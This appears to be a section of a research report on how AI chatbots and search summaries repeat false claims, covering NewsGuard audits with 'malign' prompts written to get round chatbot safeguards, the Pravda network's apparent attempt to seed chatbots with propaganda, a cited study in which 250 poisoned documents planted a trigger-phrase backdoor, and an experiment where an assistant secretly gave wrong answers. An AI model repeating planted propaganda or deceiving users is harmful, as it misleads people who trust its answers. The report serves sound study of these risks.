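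OpenAI also said that the test didn't reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. This could explain many of the visual errors. A model that can't open a link can only guess at the content from the wording of the question, though ChatGPT could have replied that it hadn't seen the picture.

### NewsGuard's audits

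NewsGuard has run the longest series of tests on false news claims. Its analysts typically choose ten false claims that are spreading that month and write three prompts about each. The "innocent" prompt is a neutral question, the "leading" prompt is worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt is written as if by someone trying to get round the chatbot's safeguards, for instance to produce propaganda. Testing ten chatbots this way produces 300 answers.

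According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to live web search.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
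|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) reports that the chatbots' broader failure rate, which counts refusals as well as false answers, fell from 49% to 35%. The share of correct answers therefore rose in the same year that the share of false ones nearly doubled. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer, which may stop someone from looking elsewhere.

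The fall in refusals doesn't explain the whole increase. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, and about 26% of those answers were false. A year later they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were false. They may have got worse at judging claims or begun answering the harder questions they used to decline.

The rate also varies a good deal from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put it at 20% in July 2025, only slightly above the August 2024 rate, and a month later it was 35%. Each audit tests only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats can add ten percentage points. NewsGuard attributed June's high rate partly to the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two state lawmakers in Minnesota, when false claims spread before accurate reports were available. Comparing two single months therefore gives weak evidence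 of a trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers in January 2026.

Differences between products were larger. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives the August 2025 rates as 57% for Inflection's chatbot, 47% for Perplexity and 17% for Gemini. The Decoder puts Claude at 10%, the lowest of the ten, and reports that Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% is three answers and Gemini's 17% is five, and their order could easily reverse in another month.

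NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells ratings and lists of false claims that AI companies can use to improve their products.

### How the question changes the answer

Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts are leading or malign. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this choice on the grounds that real users often want support for what they already believe, and that propagandists use chatbots too. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many questions come from each group. The 35% is therefore an average over NewsGuard's own mix of prompts, and the rate is probably lower for people who ask neutral questions.

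The malign prompts also measure a different harm. If a propagandist asks for a false article and gets one, the chatbot has helped produce propaganda, but it hasn't misled the person who asked. The innocent and leading prompts are better evidence of how often chatbots misinform their users.

Maristany de las Casas tested how a question's wording affects the sources chatbots use, putting 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and collecting 300 answers. The questions were neutral, biased or malicious. On peace talks, the neutral question was about the main obstacles to peace, the biased one was "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?" and the malicious one, supposedly from a journalist, was a request for details of how Ukraine and NATO were prolonging the war for profit. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers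 to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones.

ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok's citations hardly depended on the wording. Some answers may have cited a Russian outlet only to report or refute its claims, but a person who already blames Ukraine is more likely to see sources that agree.

The language of the question made little difference to these citations, but it has mattered in other tests. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots failed on more than half of the prompts in Russian and in Chinese, counting declining to answer as a failure. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models answered more positively about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's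 control of the media, which affects much of the available Chinese text.

Where a chatbot was made can also matter. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of false claims favourable to China, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the difference arose because the Chinese chatbots refused to discuss sensitive subjects, so the figures don't show that those chatbots repeated Chinese propaganda twice as often.

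### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

None of these audits shows whether people would have done better with an ordinary search. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared assistants with ordinary search, using 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and used no malign prompts.

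NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the search summaries from all but Yandex, which rarely produced one.

NPR asked three things about each AI answer:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by directly challenging the false assumption?
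- Did it accurately analyse the claim or its sources at any point?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and one with any mixture as "muddled". NPR checked only the central claims, not every sentence.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise of the question about why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, which Russia had shelled. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

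To compare AI answers with search results, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A first page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was generous to the search engines, because a single relevant link offering only background was enough to pass, even if the links above it were false. Even so, chatbots failed less often than search results, while search summaries failed more often.

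Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed on, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

Google disagreed with the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers had provided useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The point about links has some merit. An accurate link could be enough for a page of search results to pass, but NPR judged a summary by its text, so a false summary beside an accurate link would still fail. Whether that is unfair depends on how many readers open the link. Google is also right that these questions can't show how often its users see propaganda, but a planted story faces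 the least competition from other sources when the question is rare.

Weak sources did not explain all of the difference between products. In most cases, AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. Claude's failed answers, however, included such sources more often than its successful ones. The sources may have misled the model, or there may have been few other sources on the questions it failed.

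Meta AI produced one of the clearest examples of laundering. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment in 2025 had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never ran the story. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread.

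Meta AI's answer did name a source, but it was the one the forgers had imitated. The answer also warned that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation from France or Ukraine, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR didn't count the answer as a debunking. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such warnings are better than nothing but do little good after a long stretch of disinformation.

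NPR presented its result as surprisingly good news for chatbots, whereas NewsGuard usually presents its audits as a warning. Yet the chatbots debunked about 75% of the claims in NPR's test and exactly 75% in NewsGuard's audit a year earlier, although that audit included malign prompts. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare chatbots with. They make many more mistakes than a careful fact-checker, but on these questions they did better than a page of links.

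### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to spread propaganda through AI answers involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, largely using machine translation. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages by March 2025 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

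The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the network was aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In March, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the stronger claim that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, again with three styles of prompt. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 34% of answers, declined to answer in 18% and debunked it in 48% (infoDOCKET, 2025).

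There is some evidence that Russian propaganda is meant to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI", according to Axios. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers it almost certain that the network is intended to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network's English site gives automated crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to copy in bulk.

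Neither point is conclusive, since ordinary websites also provide such directories to attract search traffic, and Dougan had an audience of Russian officials to impress. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Even if the network is meant to influence chatbots, that doesn't show that it succeeds.

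### Grooming or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues tested whether chatbots draw on the network's pages generally, or only where better pages are missing. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Three concerned well-known claims that journalists had thoroughly debunked, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" Five came from NewsGuard's report. The other five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as one about the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

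Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, four used the link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and Grok gave the other six.

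Twenty of the links appeared in answers to the obscure questions, 14 in answers to NewsGuard's questions, and none in answers to the three well-known ones. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions, so they think data voids better explain the pattern. They also note that the network copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them, which someone targeting voids would be unlikely to do.

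That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a network that republishes everything doesn't need to know where the voids are. Some of its millions of articles will fill them anyway. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher quoted by Pulse-Z, told the UK parliament that there was less news about Ukraine than before, and that language models would cite the views of a network that filled the gap quickly. If she is right, the void explains why assistants cite the network's pages, and the network may still be exploiting it on purpose.

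The study also provides less evidence about training data than its title suggests. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from its training, from other sites that repeated the same stories, or from hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because several chatbots made the same errors, but they did not test the alternatives. Counting links can't detect false claims that a model learned in training, which is the main fear about grooming.

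### Why 5% and 34% can both be right

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own prompts were plain yes-or-no questions, while most of NewsGuard's were leading or malign, which alone would produce a large difference in results.

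Timing probably contributed. The researchers used NewsGuard's questions about a month after its report came out, so the chatbots could find pages that debunked those claims. In an informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard replies to such retests that it tests claims while they are spreading and that later answers will differ. That is reasonable, but it makes the original result hard for outsiders to check. In NewsGuard's own tests, the chatbots' failure rate on the network's claims, including refusals, fell from about 52% in March to 24% in May (*AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025).

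Other researchers have found few links to the Pravda network. Only two of the links that Maristany de las Casas examined came from Pravda sites, although 18% of the answers included Russian state-attributed sources. Focusing on this network may therefore distract from better-known outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and from sites that repost their work. For example, ChatGPT cited an obscure Azerbaijani site's copy of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes alongside reliable sources.

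A more recent test found that a small propaganda site can feature quite prominently in chatbots' answers about the subjects it covers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the test, in which the British think tank Demos examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, founded this supposed human rights group, which the EU and the US have sanctioned. Demos took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in English, French and German.

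About 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way. Another 17% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 31% discussed the subject without telling the reader about the sanctioned source. GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the group's articles as evidence for the claim about human meat.

OpenAI responded that this model had been retired and had never powered the public ChatGPT, and Mistral also distinguished its raw model from its finished product. The percentages may therefore be too high for the products most people use. The claims were also so strange that few reliable outlets would have covered them, which again suggests a data void. Someone created this one deliberately, by inventing both the stories and a human rights group to publish them.

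A working paper by Wack supports the idea that missing information matters. According to NPR, it found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. A propaganda network can control only the supply of questionable sources, and news organisations and fact-checkers can add reliable ones.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a test of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Across 2,268 answers, the models rejected the fabrication in 81%, repeated it in 3% and left the reader unsure in 16%. They rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others.

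Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already attracted attention, so other coverage may account for some of this difference. But the models used vocabulary from the published corrections when those corrections were available during training, which suggests that they had learned from them. This kind of protection takes months to arrive, so it helps against a recycled story about biological weapons but not a new one.

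### Has Pravda reached the training data?

An AI company can block a propaganda site from live search at any time, but removing the site's influence from a trained model is much harder. Training data therefore matters even if Pravda links are rare today.

DFRLab searched for the network in Common Crawl's web archive, which held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl's monthly releases each contain around 2 billion items, so even if one release included all 40,000 articles, they would be only one item in 50,000. They could still be a large share of the text on an obscure subject.

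DFRLab tested whether propaganda in Common Crawl's web archive reaches a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the openings of known articles and letting it continue. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta filters and deduplicates its training data, so a page's presence in the archive doesn't mean that a model learned from it.

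The Llama test couldn't settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab still concludes that the archived pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could change what a model states about a war that many other documents describe.

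Some developers have acted before it's clear whether grooming works. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open language model whose developers removed the Pravda network, other EU-sanctioned sites and other known sources of disinformation from its training data. They believed they were the first to filter state propaganda this way. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents that Wikipedia articles have also linked to Pravda pages, so blocking the sites won't catch everything. A direct test of grooming would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and ask both about the war with live search switched off.

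## Do readers believe AI answers, and do they check them?

The audits and hoaxes described so far measured what AI products wrote, not how it affected readers. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews, but note that they did not measure whether the errors changed anyone's beliefs. A false answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it, and a reader who opens the sources may notice the error first.

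Trust, checking and belief need to be measured separately because they don't always occur together. Someone who says in a survey that they distrust AI may still act on an AI answer about a bus timetable. Someone else may open no links and still form a true belief because the answer was right.

### Trust and reference links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how much 4,927 American adults trusted AI search answers in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers from an early version of Google's AI Overviews to the same nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The wording stayed the same, but the presentation varied by group. One group saw plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the text laid out as a featured snippet, with a note that AI had not written it. Other groups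 saw the AI answer with reference links, with coloured highlighting of doubtful statements, or with a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful. Participants rated the answers on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

The AI label made very little difference to trust. People rated the supposed search result 0.04 points higher, and whether that gap was statistically significant depended on the test. They were also 0.14 points more willing to share it with a friend.

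Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points. To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken link or, less often, a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants who had links spent extra time on their first question, but even on that question a bad link had no detectable effect.

Li and Aral describe this as a "veneer of rigor" that creates trust whether or not the references are sound. But the effect is small, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Each altered answer had only one bad link, and nobody asked the participants to check anything. The most likely explanation is that few of them opened the links, but the study can't confirm this because it counted all clicks on a page that also contained the rating questions.

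Readers responded to a warning they could see without clicking. Highlighting reduced trust by 0.16 points, the largest effect of any design. Highlighting only the doubtful statements reduced trust more than highlighting well-supported ones as well.

### How often people open the sources

The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). People clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of their visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often, on 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

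These figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, which may need fewer clicks. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the search, but other differences could still contribute. The researchers identified which searches produced an overview by rerunning them in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

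*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026, the researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension for two weeks. In one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or were unsure. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of them uninstalled the extension or got round it, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

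The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups. The two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of them triggered an overview. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads.

| Type of search | Google as usual | Overviews deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
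| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. Agarwal and Sen later revised these effects slightly, to a 39.8% reduction and a 34.5% increase. The whole reduction in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google places more than 80% of them. But Google chooses the position, so searches with an overview lower down may differ in other ways.

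Agarwal and Sen also report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks on pages with an overview, that is roughly three clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still very few.

People who use assistants seem to check a little more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT's users checked references the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was high even for chatbots whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen.

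### What a missing click shows

A reader who doesn't click hasn't seen the page behind the answer, but they might not have checked the answer even if Google had shown no overview. In the group without overviews, many people probably clicked to find an answer rather than to verify one they already had. More than half of their searches also ended without a click.

A missing click also doesn't show that the reader believed the overview. They may have distrusted it and given up, or compared it with the short extracts under the other results. Agarwal and Sen found that people were about equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw overviews, but people can be satisfied with a false answer they don't know is false.

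Clicking a citation isn't a thorough check either, because an AI answer can accurately repeat an unreliable source. The reader also has to judge the page itself or see what others have written. The loss of clicks on ordinary search results is therefore more worrying than the neglect of citations. The largest losses were among the first three results, which are often the easiest places to find a second opinion.

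### What people learn from chatbots

Low rates of checking would matter less if the answers usually left people better informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) investigated this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of the chatbot users, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters.

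In a separate randomised trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four subjects with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two subjects served as a baseline for how much ratings changed without research.

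Doing research increased participants' belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The chatbot group's improvement differed from the search group's by only 0.02, with an error range of −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average for both subjects combined, compared with 20 for search users.

Given the margin of error, chatbots could have taught people anywhere from roughly a third less than search did to 50% more. The title's "as effectively" is therefore slightly too strong, but the trial is evidence against a large loss of knowledge on these subjects.

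Luettgau and colleagues then ran a second trial with 1,711 people, in which they instructed GPT-4o either to persuade users of a particular view or to support whatever they already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* suggests in its summary that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

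The most important limitation for this report is that the chatbots did not search the web. They answered from their training, so a planted page or a fresh rumour could not enter the conversation. Journalists and researchers had also covered all four subjects at length. The trial therefore provides good evidence about well-known political issues but hardly any about data voids.

### One-sided summaries

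*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a less comforting result from an experiment with mock search pages. In the experiment, 2,004 American adults looked at a page of results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of roughly 100 words. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, so the summary slanted the information on the page without adding to it.

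| Outcome, on a six-point scale | Shift after a summary of benefits | Shift after a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 points |
| View on policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 points |

All the shifts were towards the summary's position. Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest for one person but could matter if a search engine gave millions of people the same slant. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject, but the effect of summaries of harms on attitudes did not show this pattern.

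The links on the page didn't work and the web addresses were invented, so participants couldn't open a source or recognise its publisher. People who had chosen the question themselves might read further and be harder to sway. Participants also gave their opinions straight afterwards, and the effect may fade with time.

These results are compatible with the AI Security Institute's. Luettgau and colleagues compared two ways of researching a subject for about nine or ten minutes. Xu, Dash and colleagues compared the same page with and without a slanted summary, in a study that typically took less than five minutes. The difference in time may help explain why a persuasive GPT-4o had no extra effect in the first study, while a one-sided summary did in the second.

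The two studies also measured different things. People's opinions can change because they learned more about a subject or for other reasons. In the Institute's first trial, doing research increased participants' agreement with progressive statements by 0.23, about equally whether they used chatbots or search engines. A shift in attitudes therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has misled anyone.

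### When the AI answer is false

Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which people took half as long with AI search as with ordinary search and were about as accurate when the model was correct. Measuring the harm when the model is wrong requires an experiment that deliberately shows people false answers.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested 917 people in the US and UK, who answered 8,253 questions about YouTube videos. The videos covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds but had secret instructions to give plausible wrong answers in the third.

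The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy most among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video. They answered only about 20% of questions correctly, 29 to 32 percentage points less than similar participants without AI. Accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 points among those who had watched it. The helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who hadn't watched.

People's confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a helpful assistant or a deceptive one, so those who had accepted false answers gave little sign of suspecting that the answers were false.

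The participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may already have been more careful people. The assistant had also been reliable for two rounds, which gave participants a reason to trust it in the third. But people come to trust commercial assistants in the same way, because those assistants are right most of the time.

Teaching people to check during a search may not help much. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), Bink, Risius and colleagues gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and a working search page. Two of the three groups also saw an AI overview that had been instructed to answer the question wrongly. One of these two groups had a chatbot that coached them in methods such as lateral reading without giving the answer. The coach didn't significantly improve their answers or lead them to explore more results, partly because talking to it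 took time they might have spent searching. The groups averaged fewer than 100 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

Reading an AI answer can move people's beliefs away from its position, as happened in 19.3% of trials in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). Misunderstanding explained much of this. When people had misread the AI's position, their beliefs moved away from it in 75% of trials, compared with 13% of the other trials. Misreading may therefore keep a false answer from misleading someone or a true one from informing them.

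### How averages can hide the harm

A chatbot can match ordinary search on average and still badly mislead people on a few questions. Suppose people do equally well with either tool on 95 out of every 100 questions, because those subjects are well covered. On the other five, a false AI answer lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, about as much as the deceptive assistant did among people who hadn't watched the video. Overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. If people are normally right about 80% of the time, a trial would need roughly 11,000 answers in each group to detect that difference reliably.

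The split between 95 and five is invented, since nobody has measured how many real searches fall into data voids. But the calculation shows why the AI Security Institute's result is compatible with serious harm elsewhere, and the institute's trial also left out obscure subjects. The harm would fall on particular people, such as a parent looking up a little-known supplement or the women who searched for Daejon Love. They have few other pages to check the answer against and often know little about the subject themselves.

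### How a false company nearly fooled a reporter

Justin Elliott, the reporter nearly misled by a real company's fictional website, had much more information to check the answer against than most people do. In 2026 he and his colleagues at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, spent weeks examining John Calce, a Texas businessman who had tried for years to fund an oil refinery. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company Calce had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website claimed more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. Elliott felt "a brief flash of panic" that they had missed a major business.

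Google's AI Overview described the company as if it were real. When Elliott searched for an award mentioned on the website, another overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients" and credited it with rapid expansion. That claim most likely came from the same website, though it looked like independent confirmation.

The reporters found no trace of the executives they looked up, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. They called the company's numbers in Texas, the Netherlands, Singapore and China, but none worked. The website's code contained a leftover instruction to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". Registration records showed that the site was created that year and led to Hostinger, which offers an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Elliott never found out who had made the site or why, and a lawyer for Calce's refinery company denied any connection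 with it.

The website alarmed Elliott first, and the AI Overviews added to the confusion by seeming to support the site. Following the Overviews' links might not have helped, since the obvious page to cite was the fake one. The reporters were suspicious because a global oil business didn't fit what they already knew about Calce, and they had the time and skill to investigate. A job applicant looking up the same company would probably have had no such reason for doubt.

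Google told ProPublica that there might be no high-quality information for "uncommon search terms like these". Hostinger took the website down after the reporters asked about it.

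## Can AI answers start or speed up an information cascade?

The two AI Overviews that troubled Justin Elliott seemed to confirm each other, although both had probably drawn on one fake website. People who can't investigate as he did often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. This is usually sensible, but it works badly if the others did the same. In an information cascade, people adopt a belief one after another because others did, setting aside their own evidence. Economists developed the theory in 1992.

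### Two restaurants

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts with a slight lean towards A, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes into A.

The second person can work out what the first person's tip was, and it cancels out her own, so she follows the slight lean towards A and eats there too. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have chosen A whatever her tip was. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and so is everyone behind him. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

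The group in this example chooses badly even though nobody in it is foolish or wants to conform. This happens because the second person ignores her own tip and so withholds it from everyone behind her, an effect Banerjee calls a "herd externality." If she had followed her tip, the third person would have chosen B, and so would all the others. A group can therefore do better if its first few members can't see what the others chose.

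### How often the crowd is wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives formulas for how often this happens. Suppose people decide in turn whether to accept a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

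The first person follows their own signal. The second person does the same if their signal agrees with the first person's decision, and otherwise tosses the coin. The chances after two people are:

both right = (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

both wrong = (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

one of each = 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

If the first two people agree, a cascade begins. A third person whose own signal points the other way should still be about 57% confident that the first two are right, and so should follow them. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The same chances then apply to the next pair, so nearly every queue eventually ends in a cascade. Each pair has a 0.595 chance of agreeing on the right answer and a 0.195 chance of agreeing on the wrong one, so the share of cascades that are wrong is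 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about one in four.

From the third person on, people's choices add no information because they would make the same decision with either signal. The thousandth person therefore learns nothing from the 997 who copied the first two. However long the queue gets, agreement in it justifies only about 75% confidence, slightly better than the 70% each person could manage alone. But if all 1,000 people had published their signals, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

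Cascades are also fragile, which Bikhchandani and colleagues consider one of their main results. Suppose someone publishes a report that contradicts the crowd and is also right only 70% of the time. Confidence in the crowd's view should fall from 75% to 57%. The next person whose own signal also contradicts the crowd should break away, no matter how many people have already joined it.

### Five pages with one source

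In the 1992 models, people understand that a long queue may be weak evidence. A more basic mistake is to count copies as separate evidence. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose five web pages make the same claim, which was initially as likely to be true as false. If each page is right 70% of the time and its writer checked the claim independently, each page multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they raise the odds to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is 98.6% confidence. If all five pages merely repeat one post that is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, or 70% confidence. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will put the chance of error at 1.4% when it is 30%.

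A reader can't tell from the text of the pages alone which figure is right. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this for two identical reports. When each is 70% reliable, together they justify 70% confidence if one is a copy of the other and about 84% if they are independent. No fixed rule that uses only the content of the reports can give both answers, so a reader or a model also needs to know where each report came from.

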